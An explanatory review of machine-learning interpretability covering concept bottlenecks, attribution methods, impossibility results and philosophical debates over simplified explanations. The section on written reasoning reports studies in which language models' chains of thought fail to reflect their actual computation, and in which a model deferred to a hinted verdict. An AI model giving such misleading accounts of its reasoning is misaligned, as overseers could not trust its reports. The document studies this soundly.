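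Researchers disagree about the cause of leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes two proposals: that the list of concepts is too short to hold what the network has learned from the image, and that the network mixes concepts before separating them. An obvious remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the final layer, as "hard" concept bottlenecks do. Concept embedding models instead give each concept a richer representation. This was meant to improve accuracy without losing interpretability, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that it can increase leakage and make the models less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks.

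Image classifiers that learn their own features, without labelled concepts, have a similar problem. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied a design that typically assigns at most five features to each class and adds them up, so anyone can follow the final step. But when they trained it on images of birds and cars, some features responded to both. They then analysed the trained model, split each of these features into separate concepts and rebuilt the final step from those concepts. The new concepts separated birds from cars perfectly. The researchers remark that models that are interpretable by design often need post-hoc analysis too.

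### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) reports the common view that opaque models perform better than interpretable ones. Rudin calls this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least when the inputs already mean something to people. Sometimes there is clearly no trade-off. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built two linear models of apartment prices in Manhattan. One used eight facts about each apartment and the other used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, but they were nearly equally accurate, both explaining 82% of the variation in price.

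Images and text are harder because a single pixel means little by itself. With a concept bottleneck, the trade-off depends on the list of concepts. If the lender's concepts omit something that helps predict repayment, the network must either predict less well or get the information another way, through leakage or a channel that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that closing such a channel can greatly reduce accuracy.

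Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues trained, has a channel of this kind. It has 8 billion parameters and writes by filling in masked words in blocks rather than one word at a time. Because it is trained on masked text, researchers can mask part of a prompt to test that part's effect without creating an unfamiliar input. The team used language models to tag millions of passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 labelled concepts, and trained a classifier to annotate the rest of the training text. Just before the final layer, Steerling-8B divides its internal state into labelled concepts, about three times as many unlabelled ones that it learns for itself, and a residual. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each word.

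To estimate how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Models with the module improved slightly faster as computing power increased. The researchers attribute this to the concept library, which makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models start at a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow. They conclude that interpretability reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Their four measures of interpretability also improved with more computing power. But the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts rose sharply in the final third of Steerling-8B's own training, so growth did not guarantee improvement.

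The table compares Steerling-8B with older open models of similar size, by average benchmark score in per cent.

| Model | Base model (7 benchmarks) | After instruction tuning (6 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

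The base model scores about 6 points below the average of the others, and the gap grows to about 12 points after training to follow instructions. The concept module could explain the gap, but so could other differences. The other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Madsen and colleagues blame some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses on too little mathematics and code in its training data and on masking too much text late in the first stage of training. The pairs of smaller models are better evidence of the module's effect because the two models in each pair differ only in the module.

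Those experiments measure how much capability a model loses when it is made partly interpretable. When the team tried removing the residual, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, the model lost so much capability that they restored the residual. By their measure, concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling-8B's predictions after the second stage of training. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which have no descriptions, so the share that people can interpret must be smaller.

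The evidence that the descriptions are accurate is also indirect. In a blind test, people rated how well a label fitted the words most typical of the passages tagged with it. Labels written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other people averaged 3.50. This tested the library of concepts, not the variables inside Steerling-8B. In a separate test of the variables, a language model compared each label with the words that the variable made more likely, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. A variable could score well on such a test and still carry information about gender as well as sports.

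The explicit concepts also did not make the model easy to control at first. After the first stage of training, the team tried to steer its writing by adding a concept to its internal state. Less common concepts responded poorly, and roughly a third never became active, however strong the intervention. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such interventions in training, which meant the model failed their own validity condition. Steering improved after they included interventions in the second stage.

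Even where all five conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the specified attribution. The sum shows that "sports" added 1.2 to a word's score, but not how the layers below activated "sports". Similarly, a loan officer can learn from a concept bottleneck that a refusal rested on an unstable job, but not why the network classified the job as unstable. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim people can understand the whole model.

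### What people do with a transparent model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built their two apartment models to find out whether transparency helps the people who use them. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Each person saw either the two-input model or the eight-input model, with its formula visible or hidden. The two models gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so almost any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

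The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with its formula hidden, though everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model's predictions.

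The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they badly overpriced it. People who could see the formula, with the $350,000 printed in it, corrected the mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave nearly the same results.

The deficit disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model. It also used a measure called weight of advice:

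|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1 million, their weight of advice is 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself in the earlier experiments, so in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the people who saw the formula did worse, as before, but with the warning there was no significant difference. This is consistent with information overload but doesn't prove it.

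The two-input formula therefore gave people one kind of understanding, the ability to predict the model, without helping them judge when it was wrong. The formula contained the explanation of the inflated price, but people had no reason to ask why this apartment was so expensive. The researchers had a reason, and used the large coefficient for bathrooms to design an apartment that the models would overprice. They note that they tested only laypeople, one task and linear models, so doctors or engineers might benefit more.

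Later work has not repeated the harm or found a large benefit. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people predicted demand for bicycles. The average error was 108.8 for those with a transparent model and 115.9 for those with an opaque one. Errors varied so much within each group (the standard deviations were 42 and 54) that a gap of 7 could easily be due to chance. The study also varied how much people could adjust the model's predictions, so it was not a direct replication.

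People can also misread an entirely faithful explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) used decision trees and logistic regression to guarantee that every explanation matched the model. Participants still drew conclusions about things the explanations did not specify. A refused applicant who learns only that debt lowers the score might likewise assume that debt matters more than income, or that paying it off would be enough.

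## What question does each post-hoc method answer?

A refused applicant who learns that debt lowers the score still doesn't know by how much, over what range or compared with whom. In the lender's formula, debt has the same slope, −3, for everyone, but in an opaque network the slope can differ for every applicant. An analyst who wants a single number for debt must therefore choose where to measure its effect and what to compare. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method requires such choices. The analyst has to decide, for instance, what it means for an input to be absent, which reference to compare with and how large a neighbourhood counts as local.

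### Two correct answers about one function

Take the function

f(x, y) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) + 0.2y

at x = 2 and y = 1, where the output is 1.2. The output rises with x until x reaches 1 and is flat after that, but it rises steadily with y.

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the other stays fixed. Here it is 0 for x and 0.2 for y, so y looks more important. Setting x to zero instead lowers the output by 1, from 1.2 to 0.2, while setting y to zero lowers it by only 0.2, to 1. By this measure x is five times as important as y.

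Both reports are correct. The gradient answers "What if x were slightly different?", and the second calculation answers "What if x were 0?" For an interventionist such as Woodward, these are interventions of different sizes on the same system.

The x part of the function comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which uses it as an objection to gradients. Under the paper's Sensitivity axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the gradient violates this axiom because it gives x zero attribution, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The axiom suits someone who wants to know why the output is higher than it would be at x = 0. But a zero attribution is correct for someone deciding whether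 to raise x from 2 to 2.1, since that change wouldn't affect the output.

Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom by adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the slope for x is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the change in x, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1. The attribution for y is 0.2, so in this example the method gives the same attributions as setting inputs to zero.

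### Fitting a line nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, the best-known local surrogate. The method samples inputs near the one being explained, runs the model on them, and gives closer samples more weight. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few inputs, and users read large coefficients as a sign that those inputs are important.

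If all the samples for the worked function have x between 1.5 and 2.5, the fitted slopes for x and y are 0 and 0.2, the same as the gradients. If the samples instead have x at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with the same spread of y values, the x part of the output is 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting line through those points has a slope of 0.2, equal to the slope for y. If the samples at 0 and 4 count half as much as the others, the slope for x falls to about 0.17, and y again has the larger slope. Nothing in the function makes one of these neighbourhoods the right one. LIME also draws its samples at random, so another draw can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

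LIME is closer to Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation than to the other philosophical accounts. Its fitted line acts as a local law from which the outputs for nearby inputs can be derived. But the line only approximates those outputs, and Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises of an explanation to be true.

### Sharing out a difference

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this output and a reference output. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

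Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ],

where the sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j, and v(J) is the output when only the inputs in J are present. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of J come before j, so the Shapley value is the average effect of adding j.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. If an absent input is set to zero, the function in the worked example gives v = 0 with neither input, 1 with x alone, 0.2 with y alone and 1.2 with both. In either order, adding x raises the output by 1 and adding y raises it by 0.2, so these are their Shapley values.

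Inputs often interact, however. For x × y at x = 1 and y = 1, again with zero for absence, each input has a Shapley value of 0.5, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1. The 0.5 is the average of two effects: 0 when the input is added first and 1 when it is added second. A Shapley value is therefore an input's share of a difference in output, and this share need not equal the effect of changing that input.

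Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the difference has a certain set of desirable properties, but their proof doesn't determine what v should be. The interventional version, a common choice, replaces absent inputs with values drawn from the data regardless of the present inputs. The conditional version averages over the cases in the data that have the same values for the present inputs.

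Suppose half of a lender's applicants have x = 2 and y = 1, and the other half have x = 0 and y = 0. The model doesn't use y, and it outputs 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. For an applicant in the first group, the interventional version attributes the full 0.5 difference from the average output to x and none to y. The conditional version attributes 0.25 to each, because y = 1 implies x = 2. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the inputs are independent.

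The conditional version resembles Salmon's early account, in which a factor is relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. The interventional version is closer to Woodward's. If a model received a defendant's race but ignored it, the conditional version could still give race a share of the score, provided race correlated with the inputs the model used.

### Asking for a different decision

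Suppose the worked function leads to a "yes" whenever its output is above 1. At x = 2 and y = 1, the answer is "yes". A counterfactual method finds the smallest change that would make it a "no". If it may change only one input, it lowers y from 1 to 0, because x would have to fall by 1.2. If the threshold were 0.5, y would have to change by 3.5 but x by only 1.7, so the method would change x instead.

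The function and the input are the same in both cases, but the contrast has changed from "Why above 1 rather than not?" to "Why above 0.5 rather than not?", so van Fraassen would expect a different answer. Counterfactuals fit contrastive questions better than the other methods do because they require a contrast. They also have the form that interventionists want, since each one specifies a change to the input and the resulting output, which anyone who can run the model can check. A slope or a Shapley value supports such a prediction only with a further assumption, such as linearity.

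Which change counts as smallest depends on the choice of units, though. If y were recorded in units a tenth the size, lowering it to zero would count as a change of 10, and the method would pick x at either threshold. A counterfactual also describes only one alternative. An applicant told that an income of 1.3 would have been enough can't be sure that 1.4 would be, unless they know that the score never falls as income rises.

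In research on causation, "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning, according to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It refers to what would have happened in this very case if someone had intervened, given what did happen. Bjøru and colleagues prefer to call the AI version "contrastive", and they measure the strict version by the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that setting a factor to a new value would have produced the other outcome, given that neither the new value nor that outcome occurred. For the loan formula and an income of 1.3, it is exactly 1. It can be lower when the factor is a concept such as a smile in a photograph, because many different sets of pixels show a smile and the classifier's output may differ between them. Bjøru and colleagues therefore add a causal model of how the concepts affect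 one another and a mapping from concepts to pixels, and their explanations are only as reliable as these additions.

They also warn against confusing a prediction with the thing it predicts. Changing the inputs changes the model's prediction but rarely changes anything in the world. For example, editing an X-ray until a classifier no longer reports pneumonia would not make the patient less ill.

### When an input is missing

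Setting x to zero is not quite the same as removing it. An applicant with no income differs from one whose income the lender doesn't know, and if part of a photograph is blacked out, a classifier can react to the black patch itself.

Suppose a network like the worked function was trained only on data in which x was between 1 and 3. Many functions fit such data equally well but differ at x = 0, where there was no training data. The drop of 1 is still a fact about the network, and an interventionist can accept it. But someone who wanted to know what x contributes in normal use has instead learned how the network behaves on inputs outside its training range.

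Madsen and colleagues call this a failure of validity, one of the conditions in their definition of interpretability. They trace most other failures of post-hoc methods to the condition of agreement, under which an attribution must predict what an intervention will do:

- **Gradients** describe tiny changes, while people usually care about larger ones. In the worked function, the gradient of 0 predicts that lowering x from 2 to 0 will have no effect, and the output falls by 1.
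- **Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information it detects.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rewrite that activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. A good reconstruction does not show that the network computes with those features, and different random seeds produce different dictionaries.
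- **Written reasoning** can be plausible without matching the computation, because ordinary training doesn't tie the two together.

They argue that all these failures occur because training rewards correct predictions but not meaningful internal variables or sensible responses to missing inputs. They propose also training for these two properties, as they did with Steerling-8B.

They are making the case for their own model, and their argument shows only that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that post-hoc methods will succeed. They acknowledge that a method can still succeed on a particular network. Researchers can test agreement for any network by making the change and comparing the result with the prediction. Validity is harder to restore after training, because no test can show what a network would have done with missing inputs if it had been trained on them.

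### What an attribution cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can work out how the model behaves near the input. Their main theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one input, each input gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

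Three simple models of a single input show the problem:

- A(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)
- B(x) = x/2
- C(x) = 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x after that

All three models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With 0 as the baseline, every complete method must give x an attribution of 1. But around x = 2 the first model is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling. A person who knows only the attribution can't tell whether to raise x, lower it or leave it alone.

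The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary beyond the neighbourhood the person is asking about, and the baseline must assign some probability to that outer range. Second, for each behaviour under test, the class of possible models must contain every function that behaves that way within the neighbourhood, whatever the other inputs are, and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption when the behaviour is piecewise linear.

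Now take any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then, for any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gets ½ for each, so no such rule can do better than guessing. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that raising the input will raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who made the second inference. They took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

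Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, and trained networks may not resemble the awkward functions in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They found the true local behaviour by moving an input up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was much better than chance on images, so completeness and linearity alone can't explain the weakness there.

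The theorem doesn't rule out every way of learning how a model behaves. All the tested methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Someone who can run the model can also try different inputs. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any effect of a given size must extend over some distance, so enough random trials will probably find it. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives.

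Later authors have overstated the result. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it shows that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which can't be right because SHAP has both. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, goes further and claims that SHAP and LIME explanations have no formal relationship to the model. But exact Shapley values are calculated from the model's outputs by a fixed formula. They correctly divide a difference, and the theorem limits what else a person can infer from them.

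Caraker and colleagues' own theorem, which has a computer-checked proof, concerns rankings of inputs by overall importance. Suppose income and debt are strongly correlated. A lender trains its network twice and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying more on income and the other more on debt. If a ranking puts one input above the other and stays the same after retraining, it must be wrong about one of the networks. So no ranking can be faithful to each network, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of inputs.

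They recommend averaging over many retrained models, which gives such inputs tied ranks. But a refused applicant wants to know about the one network that refused them, and an averaged ranking instead describes what the lender's training procedure tends to produce.

*The Query Channel* (2026) identifies a different kind of limit. LIME and a common version of SHAP explain a model by masking inputs and recording the outputs. These results may contain too little information to recover a simple and correct explanation, even if one exists.

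### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the recipient of an explanation already knows. Suppose a loan applicant knows that the lender's model belongs to some class of functions. The lender's decision narrows the class to the functions that give this output for this applicant. An explanation narrows it further, to the functions for which the explanation method would also have produced this explanation.

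Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions, not just a function or two. More exactly, they consider the combinations of outputs that the remaining functions could give to n other cases drawn at random. The explanation is informative for n if, with positive probability, there are fewer such combinations after the explanation than after the decision alone. A method is informative for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and almost every input, its explanations are informative once n is large enough. It is fully uninformative if, for all those functions and almost every input, its explanations are not informative for any n.

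In the best case, an applicant who knows that the lender's model is linear can reconstruct the whole formula from the score of −0.5 and the gradients 2 and −3. If the model might also have tiny wiggles on top of the line, the applicant learns nothing from the same gradients, because a wiggle can have any slope at one point without noticeably affecting the outputs elsewhere.

The table gives the main theorems. They apply to tabular data whose distribution has a positive density, and the gradient results also assume that the input space is closed and bounded. The trees have outputs between −1 and 1.

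| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even if their gradients are continuous and bounded; all polynomials | Functions with bounded gradients that change no faster than a fixed rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (interventional) | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees with one input each | Trees up to a fixed depth |
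| Counterfactual, not guaranteed nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions of limited steepness, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed nearest | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

For a model that sums trees with one input each, SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly, except that it subtracts the contribution's average. But when a tree is deep, a small change in its input can completely change the contribution, so you can't infer one applicant's attributions from another's, even if the two are similar. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

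A nearest counterfactual is informative because every input closer to the original gets the same decision as the original. For the refused applicant, the nearest approved case is 0.5 ÷ √13 ≈ 0.14 away, so every applicant closer than that is refused too. However, practical search methods rarely guarantee that they have found the nearest case.

These definitions set a different standard from interventionism. Any correct counterfactual gives a true answer to one what-if question, but these definitions don't count that answer as informative, because a random sample will almost never contain the exact case it describes. That seems too strict for an applicant who can match the counterfactual exactly, but it is reasonable for one who will reapply with a slightly different income and debt.

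The positive results can also mean very little in practice. The proof for trees of depth K relies on samples large enough to use up all 2ᴷ possible leaves, which is more than a million at depth 20. Günther and colleagues agree that their framework shows whether an explanation carries information, but not how much. They consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for high-stakes uses, and say programmers can still use uninformative explanations to look for bugs. When the stakes are higher, they suggest giving the recipient both the explanation and information about how complex the model can be.

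### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A model assessing a loan might write that the applicant's debt equals their income, that repayment is therefore doubtful, and that the lender should refuse. This resembles Zerilli's explanation by reasons. But the model generates each new word from the words before it, so the written reasoning is part of the computation as well as an apparent description of it. It could affect the answer while describing the rest of the computation badly.

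Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which reasoning steps affect a model's answer. They cut the reasoning off after each step, had the model continue 50 times, and recorded the proportion of continuations that reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in that proportion when the step is added. In one geometry problem, two steps differed in importance, though nothing in their wording shows which one mattered. The proportion did not change when the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but it rose from about 52% to 94% when the model later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A.

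Steps that clearly changed the proportion, by more than 10 percentage points, were rare, making up 1.8% of steps in one set of mathematics problems. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. The best model not trained for the task scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half the maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right.

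They also gave a model 100 stories about people's conduct and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one reasoning step that affected the answer. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. In most of the others, the model was already tending toward its final answer, and the reasoning had no measurable effect.

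Du and colleagues point out that a step can score zero even when the answer depends on the intermediate result it states. If the model would have worked out that result in any continuation, writing it down doesn't change the probabilities. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to list the features active in five models when they answered directly and when they answered after reasoning. Removing the shared features from the direct run lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of other active features, so the shared features do support the answer. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of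 the time, where chance would give 50%. Some features that affected the answer also never appeared in the written reasoning. The experiment shows that the two runs rely on common features, but not that the written reasoning describes those features.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how a model's internal states and its text develop as it reasons. The two develop more similarly when the reasoning is faithful, particularly near the end, so a mismatch could be a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

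*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that needs no access to the model's internals. If the model writes that debt was decisive, a tester changes the debt, runs the model again and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. This treats the written reasoning as counterfactual claims and checks them by intervention. Developers could also train models to write reasoning that passes the test. A pass would show that the factors in the text affect the decision, but the model might still have used them in a different way from the one it wrote down.

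## Can a simplified account of a model still explain?

An account as complicated as the opaque model it describes wouldn't help anyone understand it, so most post-hoc accounts leave out or misdescribe some of what the model does. They therefore conflict with factivity, the requirement that an explanation rest on truths. Hempel and Oppenheim insisted on factivity, and Rudin's case against explaining opaque models relies on a similar requirement. Her critics mostly reply that scientists often use deliberate falsehoods in their explanations.

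### Why Rudin says such accounts must be wrong

Rudin argues in four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that reproduces most of an opaque model's behaviour.
2. If the second model matched the opaque one everywhere, it could do the same job, and nobody would need the opaque one.
3. A second model that can't replace the opaque one must therefore be wrong about some inputs.
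4. Its users don't know which inputs those are, so they can't rely on it for any particular input.

Suppose a lender's surrogate model agrees with its network on 90% of applicants. A refused applicant can't tell whether their own case is among the 10% that the surrogate gets wrong. Rudin concludes that the applicant can trust neither the explanation nor the network.

The first step limits the argument to surrogates. A counterfactual, such as the statement that the network would have approved this applicant at an income of 1.3, doesn't reproduce the network and can be exactly true, though incomplete. Rudin objects to incomplete accounts on separate grounds. In one of her examples, the heatmap of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the heatmap of the evidence that it shows a flute. The heatmaps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not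 how the network uses it.

A practical reply to the fourth step is that the lender can run both models on the applicant's data and see whether they agree. But a surrogate can match a decision and still give the wrong reason for it, as in Rudin's example of the surrogate that mentions race. She thinks journalists at ProPublica may have been misled in this way about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. They fitted a linear model to it, found that their model depended on race as well as on age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. If risk falls steeply with age at first and then levels off, a straight line misses part of the effect of age, and that part can show up in the linear model as an effect of race.

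For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would rather avoid the need for simplified accounts. She proposes that nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker requirement would only make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate interpretable ones are. COMPAS shows why either requirement might matter. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from the data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

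Rudin had not come across a high-stakes task that needed an opaque model, but she accepts that one might exist. Her stronger rule would permit an opaque model for such a task, and the people affected would still want the model explained.

### Accounts with a limited domain

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, agree that surrogates are approximations and compare them to scientific models. Newton's physics is accurate enough for most everyday engineering, but satellite navigation would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Newton's physics is useful because engineers know where it stops being accurate enough. Someone who relies on a surrogate likewise has to know which inputs it is accurate for, which it fails on, and which nobody has checked.

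Suppose the lender's network lowers the score by 3 points for each unit of debt up to 2 units, and further debt has no effect. In a surrogate fitted to applicants with small debts, each unit of debt would lower the score by 3 points. An applicant with 4 units who relied on the surrogate would expect to gain 3 points by paying off one unit, but would gain nothing. If the lender adds "for debts of up to 2 units", the false general claim becomes a true restricted one, which Hempel and Oppenheim could accept as a premise.

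The domain is harder to state when inputs interact. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow the example of a creature with six legs and four wings, which most people would take for a bee. If it has three wings, they will assume it lost one. If it has two, they may decide it is a fly, and they will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" describes these judgments, and any short statement of where a given weight holds will leave out the number of legs.

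This defence succeeds only if somebody has tested the surrogate's domain and the recipient understands the result. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that AI researchers generally avoid such testing. They think surrogates can be extremely useful to experts, who can answer their own what-if questions, but they doubt that people affected by a decision benefit much. They prefer to give those people contrastive explanations, such as counterfactuals, which a program can compute exactly. Mittelstadt later described surrogates as tools from which people can derive explanatory statements, so someone also has to derive those statements correctly.

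### Idealisation or distortion

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood that serves a purpose. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses the concept to answer what he calls the rationalisation objection, that a surrogate probably doesn't provide much understanding because it computes something different from the opaque model and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that the conclusion follows, because the same is true of many successful scientific models.

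One of his examples concerns vampire bats, which must feed every night and share blood with bats that failed to find any. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists treat it as a repeated game in which a bat that shares now receives help later. Their model falsely assumes that bats interact only in pairs and belong to an infinite population that reproduces asexually. But without these assumptions, so many other factors would affect the result that nobody could pick out the benefit of reciprocal sharing.

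Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models can work in a similar way. They are simple enough to follow, they highlight factors that make no important difference by setting their weights to zero, and they direct attention to one causal pattern among many. In a well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Although the network doesn't compute LIME's linear equation, a developer who learns about the snow can predict that the classifier will fail on pictures of huskies in snow. This ability matters because, on the account Fleisher adopts, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causal patterns.

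Fleisher concedes that anyone can make up a simple model that is obviously false. Simplicity and the other two features are therefore only evidence of idealisation, and only when the model is otherwise successful. For LIME, success includes matching the network closely near the input. His argument shows that a false account can provide understanding, but not that any particular LIME output does. He also sets a stricter standard for explanations meant to justify a decision. If a lender tells an applicant that low income was the reason for a decision, income must actually have driven it.

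In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) adopts Michael Strevens's view that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but it meets this condition at low pressure and high temperature, where the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM used an assumption that failed the condition in a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. RIVM later removed the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms.

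Sullivan turns the condition into tests for post-hoc accounts. Let b be the opaque model and e the explanation model. One test requires the same output for every input:

e(x) = b(x) for all x.

Another concerns the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If X is the full set of inputs, removing any set Y of the supposedly irrelevant ones must leave the decision unchanged:

b(X − Y) = b(X).

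Removing inputs one at a time can fail to show which ones led to a decision. For example, a network might refuse applicants who have either a certain postcode or a certain employer. If an applicant has both, removing only one leaves the refusal in place, but removing both reverses it.

Rudin says that a simpler account that passed the matching test would make the original model unnecessary. The removal test is more promising because it concerns the reasons for a single decision, but a network's response to a missing input depends on what the tester puts in its place. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried out the removal test. She points to indirect evidence against LIME and SHAP, including work by Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers whose most important input neither method revealed. In a comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the opaque model about 85% of the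 time. She accepts that requiring a test to hold only with high probability might be good enough for finding bugs, but a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. An attack that works against LIME may not work against SHAP. But nobody has a rule for combining conflicting accounts, and giving people several may confuse them. She thinks this approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

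### Truth within stated limits

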